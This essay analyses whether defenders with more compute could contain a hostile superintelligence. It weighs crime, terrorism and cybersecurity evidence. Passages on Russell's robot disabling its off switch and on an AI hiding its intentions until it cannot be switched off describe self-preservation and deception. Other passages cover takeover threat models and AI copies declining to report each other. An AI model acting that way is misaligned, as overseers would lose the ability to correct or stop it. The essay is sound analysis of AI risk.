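# The Balance-of-Power Argument about AI Risk: Does Society's Resilience to Persistent Threats Extend to Advanced AI?

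## What is the balance-of-power argument about AI?

Proponents of the balance-of-power argument claim that the harm a hostile artificial intelligence (AI) system can do depends on how powerful it is compared with whatever opposes it, not on its power alone. If most capable AI works for people who want to keep order, they argue, one dangerous advanced system, or even several, need not cause a catastrophe, because defenders can contain them roughly as police forces contain criminals.

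The balance-of-power argument is a reply to the fear that advanced AI could escape human control. Engineers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and training sometimes produces behaviour that nobody wanted. An AI is *aligned* if it reliably pursues what its legitimate overseers intend, and *misaligned* if it does not. A terrorist is not a legitimate overseer, so the argument groups a system that faithfully carries out a terrorist's orders with the attackers. Misalignment in a weak system is a nuisance, but many researchers fear it in a *superintelligence*, an AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks, because people might be unable to correct or stop such a system. On the most pessimistic view, a single misaligned superintelligence would be enough to end human control over the future. Proponents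 of the balance-of-power argument deny this and think hostile AI could become a *chronic threat*, a danger that societies never eliminate but keep at a level they can bear, like crime or malicious software.

### Barak's version

In January 2025, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a short version of the argument in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. His sixth and last point is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. Barak also works on alignment and safety at OpenAI, but he described the opinions as his own. He warned readers that he had left out hedges for readability.

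Barak begins with North Korea. He considers its leader, Kim Jong Un, about as "misaligned" as a human being can be. Kim commands more than 50 nuclear bombs, each at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and probably biological and chemical weapons. Two hundred years ago, a state with that arsenal might have ruled the world. Today it is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per capita. Since only the surrounding world differs between the two cases, Barak concludes that relative power, not absolute power, limits what a hostile agent can do.

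The comparison supports the half of that conclusion about conquest better than the half about destruction. It shows that North Korea cannot rule a world full of stronger states, but not that it cannot do terrible damage, since a nuclear bomb destroys a city however many bombs the other side has. Relative power plainly determines who can conquer whom, but it limits destruction only if the stronger side can use its strength to intercept an attack, discover it early, or deter the attacker.

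Barak then applies the comparison to AI. He proposes measuring intelligence in units of *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, though he admits that this is somewhat oversimplified. In the comments under the copy of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, he explains that he means the total intelligence at a group's disposal, which he takes to be proportional to the compute it controls, rather than the number of individual superintelligences. People can use compute, like money or steel, for attack, for defence, or for neutral business for profit. Barak argues that the present world order survives because the resources that go into defence, policing and other ways of keeping the peace dominate those of criminals, terrorist groups and rogue states. AI will make each unit of resources more effective for both sides, so the same equilibrium should hold as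 long as the defenders' intelligence dominates the attackers'.

Barak does not claim that AI will help attackers and defenders equally. He concedes that the ratio of defence to attack needed to keep a society safe may change, but he argues that the attacker's gain is finite and expects it to be manageable, for two reasons. First, very large attacks may take disproportionately more effort than small ones. Killing a thousand people in a single terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many attacks, and he draws the relation between effort and damage as an S-shaped curve. Second, a lack of intelligence may not be what holds attackers back. Looking at Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 7 October 2023, he finds that better intelligence, meaning both information about the enemy and the ability to reason, would often have helped the defender most. Many such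 attacks did not even advance the attackers' own aims, and a cleverer attacker might not have carried them out. This last point is less reassuring about a misaligned superintelligence, which, unlike those attackers, would presumably be good at working out which attacks serve its ends.

### The premises

Barak presents this as a line of thought, not a formal argument, but it can be set out in the following steps.

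1. Defenders start with far more resources, including AI, than attackers.
2. AI amplifies attack and defence by comparable factors.
3. No single actor, human or machine, pulls decisively ahead of all the others.
4. The AI systems on the defenders' side stay loyal to the people they serve.
5. Therefore defenders can contain a hostile AI, even a superintelligent one, as they now contain criminals, terrorists and rogue states.

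The conclusion also depends on the claim that defenders' superior resources are what keep today's threats in check, which Barak asserts in one sentence. If much of the containment has another cause, such as terrorists' incompetence or criminals' need for a functioning society to live off, then the equilibrium could break down even if defenders kept their superior resources.

Let *D* and *A* be the resources of defenders and attackers, and let AI multiply the usefulness of each unit by *d* and *a* respectively. The effective ratio of defence to attack is then (*D* / *A*) × (*d* / *a*). Suppose, purely for illustration, that defenders start with a hundred times the attackers' resources and that AI helps attackers ten times as much as it helps defenders. The effective ratio falls from 100 to 10, which is a large loss but still leaves the defenders well ahead. This is why the argument can tolerate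 a large error in premise 2. It can tolerate much less error in premise 4, because each system that changes sides both weakens the defenders and strengthens the attackers. If AI helps both sides equally but a tenth of the defenders' systems change sides, 90 units face 11 and the ratio drops to about 8. If half of them change sides, the defenders are outnumbered.

On premise 1, Barak does not assume that the market alone will give defenders the advantage. He wants developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of compute to safety research, monitoring and countermeasures at all times. He also hopes that bodies at least somewhat accountable to the public will control compute, as they largely control money and weapons now. One commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* objected that misaligned systems are easier to build than aligned ones, so careful companies will always lag a little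 and the most powerful AIs at any moment will be misaligned. Barak replied that companies have a commercial reason to spend more on alignment because customers need AI they can rely on. As others in the same discussion pointed out, this reply works for failures that customers notice, but not for a system that behaves well only as long as doing so benefits it.

Premise 2 concerns the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. It is closely related to the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which holds that people with aligned AI and the same resources could equally use any plan that a misaligned AI could use to gain influence. The two are not equivalent, because a group can match an attacker by copying its plan for getting rich but cannot protect anyone from a plague by copying its plan for releasing one.

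Premise 3 rules out a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others combined. How plausible such a lead is depends mostly on the speed of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would give rivals time to catch up with the leader, but in a fast one, a lead of a few months might be worth as much as North Korea's two-century lead. Barak expects several competing developers in several countries to improve AI continuously and unevenly, with no discrete moment at which human-level AI arrives.

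Barak claims least about premise 4. He calls an AI aligned if it follows the letter and spirit of specifications that people have written, and he says that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this as reliably as high-stakes uses require, or when an adversary supplies part of the system's input. In his March 2026 update, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but he judges that the improvement still falls short of what the higher stakes require. Others doubt the premise for a different reason. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, objects to the idea of a balance of power among many AI systems. He argues, among other things, that developers across the industry use similar training methods, which may all fail together.

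### What Barak does not claim

Critics sometimes attack a stronger conclusion than the one Barak draws. He does not say that the world is guaranteed to be safe, and he accepts that a misaligned superintelligence could cause massive harm. He denies that there is some absolute level of intelligence at which the mere existence of one misaligned system would doom humanity. He therefore rejects Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, on which some level of technology devastates civilisation by default unless prevention and global governance become much stronger. He also grants that if the world contained only one superintelligence, and it wanted to destroy humanity, humanity would be lost. By his own account, then, the argument depends on Premise 3.

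Barak states the most demanding of the limits only in his replies to commenters. Hostile AIs must be "completely dominated", and his model is the nuclear superiority of the United States over North Korea, not its position towards Russia. Fear of retaliation has kept the United States and Russia from destroying each other, but Barak is evidently unwilling to rest human survival on a similar standoff with a machine. The argument therefore needs aligned systems to be stronger than misaligned ones by a wide margin, and evidence that they will merely outnumber them would not establish that.

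A society could survive a hostile AI by Barak's standard and still suffer serious harm. Barak cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments imposed harsh restrictions on their own citizens, as evidence that they can act quickly. He suggests to one commenter that, in an extreme case, governments might confine people to their homes for weeks or months and hand out gas masks while they worked out a solution. He also sets aside mass surveillance and the strengthening of authoritarian governments, as harms that technical measures alone cannot address.

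### Three claims that people run together

The balance-of-power argument often appears alongside two other reasons for calm, that societies adapt to new dangers and that intelligence alone does not confer power. All three can be true, but different evidence bears on each, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

The claim that defenders will outweigh attackers is the oldest of the three in the public debate about AI companies. When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy asked its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whether giving AI to everyone would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". Within days, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted this answer in *Should AI Be Open?*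 (Alexander 2015) and replied that it assumes AI will improve slowly enough for many people to have comparable systems, and that those people will be able to control them. These assumptions are premises 3 and 4, and they have been the points of dispute ever since.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, gave the claim its best-known wording. In an interview with TIME in early 2024, he argued for releasing AI as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". Then "it's my good AI against your bad AI." He said that if someone builds a badly behaved AI, by accident or on purpose, smarter and better-behaved ones will take it down, and he compared this to the way societies use police and armies. His interviewer objected that police and armies hold a monopoly on force, which they would lose if AI companies released *open-weight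 models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. LeCun answered that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly.

In this exchange, Barak argues that defenders are safe because they control most of the compute, while LeCun argues that they are safe because everyone has access and the well-meaning majority keeps ahead. In an earlier Facebook debate, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun had gone further and denied that defenders need any advantage in resources. He wrote that a machine built solely to neutralise an evil superintelligence would win every time with a similar amount of computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Barak's demand for complete domination is far more cautious. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who summarised the earlier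 debate as it went along, objected that guardian machines would carry weapons and could be misaligned themselves.

The claim that societies adapt is about *resilience*, the capacity of a society to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. LeCun made it in the same Facebook debate when he compared AI with early jetliners, which lost their wings, and early cars, which had no seat belts. Barak made a version of it in 2023, in *Thoughts on AI safety*. He conceded that AI might help someone learn to make a bomb, but doubted that it would increase access to harmful information more than the internet had. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since made resilience the centre of their proposals for AI policy. Making jetliners safer did not require outspending an opponent. Engineers studied the wreckage and built better aircraft, which works only where the first failures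 are survivable and there is time to learn from them. Barak writes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that commercial aviation took 50 years to cut its rate of deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold, and that we will not have 50 years with AI.

LeCun was also an early advocate of the claim about intelligence and power. In the Facebook debate, he argued that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, whose size and needs would leave it open to physical attack. He also argued that a virus can kill a person despite being infinitely less intelligent. If this is right, a superintelligence without factories, money or allies is less dangerous than its name suggests. But defenders who count on superintelligent help are also relying on intelligence to produce practical results, and Barak makes the same assumption when he measures the contest in compute. Someone who thinks intelligence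 counts for little should expect material resources to decide the contest, and should take less comfort from the defenders' lead in AI.

LeCun often adds a claim about motive. He told TIME that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate, and that "it's not the smartest among us who are the chiefs". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already answered him in the 2019 debate. Russell argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, even if it has no desire for power, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. This dispute is about whether hostile AIs will arise at all, whereas the balance-of-power argument assumes that some will.

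## What contains crime and terrorism?

Barak credits defenders' superior resources with containing today's attackers, but police forces and armies are only one of several constraints on criminals and terrorists. Few people want to kill strangers in large numbers, and most of those who do are not good at it. Plotters who recruit helpers risk betrayal, those who are caught go to prison, and ordinary criminals need a working society to live off. An AI might escape some of these constraints, so how well the comparison holds depends on how much each one contributes to containing human attackers.

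### How much harm gets through

Countries record homicide more reliably than any other crime. *Intentional Homicide* (2026), a guide to the statistics of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), defines it as any unlawful killing by someone who meant to kill or seriously injure, including killings by terrorists. The UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions* puts the world rate at 5.1 victims per 100,000 people in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015. In a world of about eight billion people, the 2024 rate amounts to some 400,000 killings a year. The rate was 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean. All these figures are partly estimates, because many countries report only in some years and UNODC fills the gaps.

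Terrorism kills far fewer people. The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) records 5,582 deaths in 2025, the lowest total since at least 2007 and about half the peak of 10,882 in 2015. Since 2007, deaths have fallen by 99 per cent in Iraq and 95 per cent in Afghanistan. Over the same period, the share of the world's terrorism deaths that occur in the Sahel, the belt of countries along the southern edge of the Sahara, has risen from under 1 per cent to more than half. Many of the worst-affected areas lie along borders where governments have little control.

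Most killers are not attempting mass murder. Organised crime and gangs account for about 22 per cent of homicides worldwide, according to the UN information service UNIS Vienna (2023). The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) found that partners and relatives committed almost 60 per cent of the killings of women and girls in 2024. A low homicide rate is therefore good evidence that a society can live with quarrels, robbery and domestic violence, but much weaker evidence about how it would cope with someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible.

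### Why homicide fell in Europe

Europe was once far more violent. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) combines modern figures for ten countries with about 390 local estimates from before national statistics existed, which historians took mostly from court records. It gives an average of 32 homicides per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries and 41 in the fifteenth. The average then fell to 19 in the sixteenth century, 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth.

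The early numbers are rough. In Amsterdam, perhaps as few as a tenth of killings led to a suspect appearing in court, so court records can greatly understate medieval violence, and the true decline may have been steeper than the recorded one. Modern medicine can make the decline look steeper than it was, because it saves people who would once have died of their wounds, but it made little difference before the late nineteenth century, by which time most of the decline had already happened. Some historians remain unconvinced, and *Hard numbers*, a critique of the psychologist Steven Pinker's popular account of the decline of violence, objects that nobody has scrutinised the underlying data well enough. Violence has also risen at times. In *Modernity Strikes Back?*, Eisner examines an increase in robbery, assault and homicide across the Western world between about 1960 and 1990.

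Eisner finds that homicide did not fall first where rulers had the most force, as it should have if superior force explained the long decline. Some Italian cities of the late Middle Ages and early modern period had one police officer for every 145 inhabitants, and others had one for every 800, yet they failed to suppress everyday violence. Rates fell early in England, where the state had few armed men, and in the Low Countries, which had no strong central government. He adds that no historian seems to think the period's many public executions had a decisive effect.

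Eisner considers trust and legitimacy a better fit. On this account, people who regarded the state as theirs took their disputes to court, and men gradually stopped feeling obliged to respond to insults with violence. He also draws on the sociologist Norbert Elias, who argued that growing trade and stable institutions rewarded people for controlling their tempers. Eisner admits that scholars devised most of these explanations after seeing the trend, so they have not been tested much. But if he is even roughly right, Europeans became safer mainly because fewer of them wanted to attack each other. The counterpart in AI would be successful alignment, whereas a balance of power is supposed to protect people when alignment has failed.

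### Leaks, punishment and detection

Defenders' resources are more effective against organised plots than against lone attackers. In the West, lone attackers carried out 93 per cent of fatal terrorist attacks over the past five years, and the Institute for Economics and Peace found that they were three times as likely to succeed as groups of two or more. They may succeed more often partly because they choose simpler attacks. But a group also gives the authorities more chances to discover a plot, since any member can inform on the others, boast or send a careless message.

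A plot quickly becomes harder to keep secret as the group behind it grows. Suppose each member independently has a one-in-ten chance of giving the plot away. The chance that it stays secret is then 90 per cent for one person, 35 per cent for ten and 4 per cent for thirty. Ambitious attacks usually need many kinds of skill and therefore many people, so the plots that could do the most damage are also the most likely to leak.

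Detection is still far from complete. Between 2022 and 2025, the authorities foiled 97 per cent of the plots that involved a minor, but only 68 per cent of those in which all the plotters were adults. Countries also rely on the threat of punishment. They held 11.6 million people in prison in 2024, about 145 for every 100,000 inhabitants, according to the UN Statistics Division. That figure doesn't measure how many other people the prospect of prison deterred, and prison also prevents crime by keeping offenders away from victims.

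Barak puts more weight on detection than on obstacles. On Windows on Theory, he recalls his former colleague, the computer scientist Butler Lampson, saying that burglars avoid a house because of its alarm, not its lock. He applies the idea to people who ask an AI for help with an attack. If the AI's refusal is the only safeguard, an attacker can keep rephrasing the request and needs only one version to work. If somebody is also watching for suspicious requests, the attacker has to escape notice on every attempt.

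### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had many of the assets that most terrorists lack. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, around two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had come to believe that the cult should hasten the apocalypse, and he was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the nonproliferation specialist Philipp Bleek describes the cult's biological programme as the most extensive known of any non-state group. He draws on CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which a team led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig interviewed cult members, some of them on death row.

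The biological programme apparently harmed nobody. The cult brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that it hoped contained botulinum toxin, an extremely strong bacterial poison. Members sprayed it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, but no one fell ill. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 the cult tried to spread anthrax, but it had only a vaccine strain. Asahara eventually suspected that American warnings about bioterrorism were meant to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

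The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The attack was serious but fell far short of an apocalypse.

Bleek attributes the biological failures largely to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a job and seldom from a manual. The head of the programme had trained in veterinary medicine and virology but had little experience with bacteria. Bleek argues that even with the right organisms, the cult would probably have failed at one of several later steps. He also blames the cult's short attention span and bungling, and warns that a future group may be less inept.

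The police deserve little of the credit. When neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the underground. In 1990 the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult thought the arrests meant a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which delayed it. It also avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria for fear that investigators could trace a purchase, so it had to rely on worse sources.

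In 1989, Aum members killed a disillusioned follower who was trying to defect. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the group's attacks and assassinations, and each crime made it harder for them to go to the police. A determined enough group could therefore limit leaks, but Aum did so by keeping its secrets among a few people, who lacked some of the skills the work required.

### The heavy tail

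Terrorist attacks vary so much in size that a typical one is a poor guide to the worst. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 to assess how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were. The database records 2,749 deaths in the attacks on New York and about 500 in the next largest event, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007.

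Clauset and Woodard first removed the New York attacks from the data. They then fitted curves to the attacks that killed at least ten people, since only the largest attacks matter for estimating extreme events. Each curve gives a probability *F* that a single attack of at least this size kills fewer than 2,749 people. If there are *n* such attacks and their sizes are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 2,749 is 1 − *F*ⁿ. Because a few large attacks can shift the fitted curve considerably, they drew 10,000 artificial data sets at random from the real one, repeated the calculation on each and averaged the results.

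The estimate depends on which curve is fitted to the data. With a power law, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size, Clauset and Woodard found a 30 per cent chance of at least one attack that large in the forty years, or 35 per cent when they let the ten-death threshold vary as well. Two other curves, which fall faster at extreme sizes, gave 19 and 11 per cent, and the data did not clearly favour any of the three. Clauset and Woodard therefore report a range of 11 to 35 per cent and conclude that an attack of this size was not a statistical outlier.

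On the fitted power law, attacks at least ten times as large are about 25 times as rare. This is consistent with Barak's view that very large attacks are disproportionately difficult, although the pattern also reflects what attackers want. On the same curve, only about one in 630 of the attacks that kill at least ten people would kill a thousand or more, but these would cause about 16 per cent of the deaths in the long run. Several quiet years are therefore weak evidence that the worst attacks have become less likely. One more attack as deadly as the one in New York would have raised the world's death toll from terrorism in 2025 by half.

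The method treats attack sizes as independent draws from a process that does not change. In *Editorial*, the introduction to a published discussion of the work, Paddock (2013) notes that commentators questioned this assumption. Clauset and Woodard concede that it cannot hold over very long periods and point out that their data already include the effects of past prevention efforts. Their estimate therefore describes a world with those defences and attackers. How far such a record can reassure people about a new kind of attacker is a separate problem.

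They also forecast the chance of another attack of that size between 2012 and 2021. The three curves gave a chance of 19 to 46 per cent if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and 4 to 12 per cent if there were about 400. Suppressing ordinary terrorism thus also reduces the danger of a catastrophe. A technology that encouraged many more people to attempt attacks would increase that danger, even if their average skill stayed the same.

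### Port-au-Prince

Defenders can also lose their advantage. Haiti has a government, a police force and foreign support, yet at least 26 gangs control up to 90 per cent of its capital, according to Global Issues' *‘Wanton, intentional infliction of incredible pain’ by gangs in Haiti* (2026), a reprinted UN News report. The Rio Times' *UN Counts 4,595 Killed in Haiti This Year* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office counted 4,595 people killed and 2,050 injured by 31 October. In a country of nearly 12 million people, that is about 39 deaths per 100,000 in ten months, close to Eisner's annual average for fifteenth-century Europe. The comparison is loose because the Haitian total includes people killed in security force operations.

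Those operations have not restored control. A second UN News report, Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), describes how the security forces drove gangs out of the neighbourhoods of Bel Air and La Saline earlier that year, but the gangs gradually returned. The UN Security Council has authorised a Gang Suppression Force, but it was still not fully deployed in November. Resources that exist on paper or in other countries can contain gangs only if someone commits them and keeps them in place.

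More than half of the killings and injuries that the UN documented between July and September occurred during operations against the gangs, and over 16 per cent of the victims of those operations had no association with gangs. Such harm can help armed groups recruit. In sub-Saharan Africa, 71 per cent of recruits to violent extremist groups named human rights abuses by state security forces as the tipping point for joining, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace. Spending more on defence can therefore create more attackers, which a simple ratio of defence to attack leaves out because it treats the two sides' strengths as independent.

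### Which constraints would bind an AI?

A misaligned AI acting on its own escapes more of these constraints than a person who uses a capable AI for an attack.

| Constraint on human attackers | Misaligned AI | Person with a capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few want mass harm | Unreliable: one flaw in training could affect every copy | Still holds, since AI does not change who wants to attack |
| Skill is scarce | Mostly absent for a highly capable system, except in physical work | Weaker, especially where attackers lack expert advice |
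| Accomplices leak or defect | Weak if copies of the system can replace accomplices | Weaker, because one person needs fewer helpers |
| Punishment deters | Uncertain: depends on what the system values | Holds, except for people who expect to die or escape detection |
| Defenders have greater numbers | Holds only while defenders control more capable and loyal AI | Holds if defenders also use AI well |
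| Attackers depend on society | Holds while the system needs people to supply power, chips and repairs | Holds for those seeking profit, but not for an apocalyptic cult |

Barak doubts that intelligence is what attackers usually lack. The Aum cult is a counterexample. It had money, facilities and willing members, and failed mostly because it lacked know-how. An expert adviser might have spotted its mistakes. But advice cannot replace all of the manual skill involved, and an attacker would still face the later steps at which Bleek expected Aum to fail.

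People have already begun to use AI in ordinary crime. In January 2025, police in Las Vegas said that a man who had blown up a truck outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available online. That August, Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them, work that would once have taken a team. The extortion case is more worrying for the balance-of-power argument because the AI replaced accomplices, any of whom might have exposed the crime.

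An attacker who uses AI instead of human accomplices may still be detected. A company that runs an AI on its own computers can look for suspicious requests, as Barak proposes, which restores some of the risk of detection that human accomplices would have created. The company cannot monitor an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machine. When the attacker is itself an AI, the closest equivalent to a human informer is another AI that reports it, but copies of the same system may have no reason to report each other.

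Deterrence is harder to judge. Prison wouldn't deter a program, but the threat of being switched off might, because a system can't pursue any goal once it is off, just as Russell's robot can't fetch coffee. The same reason could lead a system to hide its intentions until nobody could switch it off. Deterrence also requires defenders to identify the culprit, which is difficult if a system can copy itself or act through other people's accounts.

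Dependence on society may restrain an AI for longer than other restraints do, because data centres need electricity, replacement parts and people to install them. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason not to exterminate them, but it could still try to rule them. The gangs of Port-au-Prince also depend on other people, since they live partly off extortion and ransom. This gives them a reason to leave most of their victims alive, but they have killed people who refused to pay or to obey their rules.

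## Has software security held up as AI learned to find flaws?

Software security is the best available test of the balance-of-power argument, because attackers and defenders both already use capable AI. Many break-ins depend on a *vulnerability*, a mistake in a program that lets outsiders do something its makers never intended. Defenders can remove the mistake with a *patch*, a corrected piece of code. A single patch can protect every computer that runs the program, but only after it is installed, and attackers have exploited delays in installation for decades.

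### How malware became a chronic threat

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a *worm*, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. By the usual estimate it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. Within weeks the US Defense Department funded a permanent team to coordinate responses to such emergencies. In February 2000 Michael Calce, a 15-year-old from Montreal, made Yahoo, Amazon, eBay, CNN and other large websites unreachable, mostly for a few hours each.

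The worms of the next few years spread faster than people could react. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), David Moore and colleagues calculated that Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw it exploited six months earlier, but tens of thousands of machines still lacked it.

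Software companies responded by making patches more regular and harder to ignore. Microsoft began releasing them on a fixed day each month in October 2003, and in 2004 it pressed Windows XP users to accept automatic updates. In 1995 Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, had started paying outsiders to report flaws, and such *bug bounties* became common after 2010. Engineers also wrote *fuzzers*, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and record the ones that make it fail. Since 2016 Google has run fuzzers for free on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By August 2023 that service had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

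In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that measures like these, not restrictions on computers or the internet, brought the worms under control. They argue that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding vulnerabilities for years, since no person can search code on the same scale. Anyone could download the tools, including attackers, but defenders gained more from them because they have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also write that, for a while, worms and teenage attackers completely upset the balance between attack and defence.

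Fuzzers are an imperfect precedent for AI. They could find flaws, but a skilled person was usually needed to turn a flaw into an *exploit*, a working means of attack. The shortage of such people protected organisations that were slow to install patches. Capable AI could remove that protection even if defenders keep their advantage in finding flaws.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, attackers released the NotPetya malware through a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to companies around the world that did business in Ukraine. The US and British governments later blamed the Russian military. In *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), the journalist Andy Greenberg reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage.

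One of the victims was Maersk, a Danish company with close to a fifth of the world's container shipping capacity. It lost most of its computers within hours, and lorries queued outside its terminals. To rebuild its network, Maersk needed a copy of the records that control who can log in to what. The malware had destroyed every copy except one in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Maersk then reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

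Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw three months earlier, but a single unpatched computer could expose patched ones on the same company network.

Ten billion dollars was only about 0.01 per cent of world economic output in 2017, so the world absorbed the loss easily. It might not have coped if the attackers had tried to stop shipping, banking and hospitals everywhere at once, but they were aiming at Ukraine. As with homicide and terrorism, part of the safety came from what the attackers wanted, and their limited aim may have contained the damage as much as anyone's defences did.

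### Finding flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix their products before attackers had a similar model. Barak predicts that trustworthy developers will tend to find new dangers first and gain time to prepare, and Glasswing was an attempt to use that time.

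How long a head start defenders need depends on how long repairs take. Suppose defenders find a flaw *L* days before attackers do, and need *r* days to write a patch and *i* more days to install it everywhere. They are safe only if *L* is greater than *r* + *i*. Defenders had a patch for six months before the Slammer worm struck, but it still spread because *i* was longer than that.

AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that defenders find. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security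 firms, checked 1,752 of those that the model rated as serious. About 91 per cent of these were real, but only 62 per cent were of high or critical severity.

These totals do not show how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models, because the partners were also searching much harder than before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

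Epoch could not establish a similar jump in AI's ability to find flaws. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

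Epoch AI still expects practical gains, because Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and rates the severity of flaws more accurately, which saves human reviewers time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos Preview simulated networks to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the result as a step up from earlier models. But Quinn reported for the technology news site DIGIT that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

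### Fixing them

Repairs have not kept pace with reports of flaws. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, and they had patched 75, or 14 per cent. Many of the reports were recent, and some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged that maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but this presumably excludes flaws still waiting for a patch.

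Later figures cover flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May totals on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives the totals for the end of November.

| Open-source flaws found by Anthropic | 22 May 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
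| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Still waiting | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number still unpatched almost tripled. An AI has already found each of these unpatched flaws, and another AI could find it again.

The security company VulnCheck gives a less favourable count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings that Anthropic listed on 2 November, less than 1 per cent. It also noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

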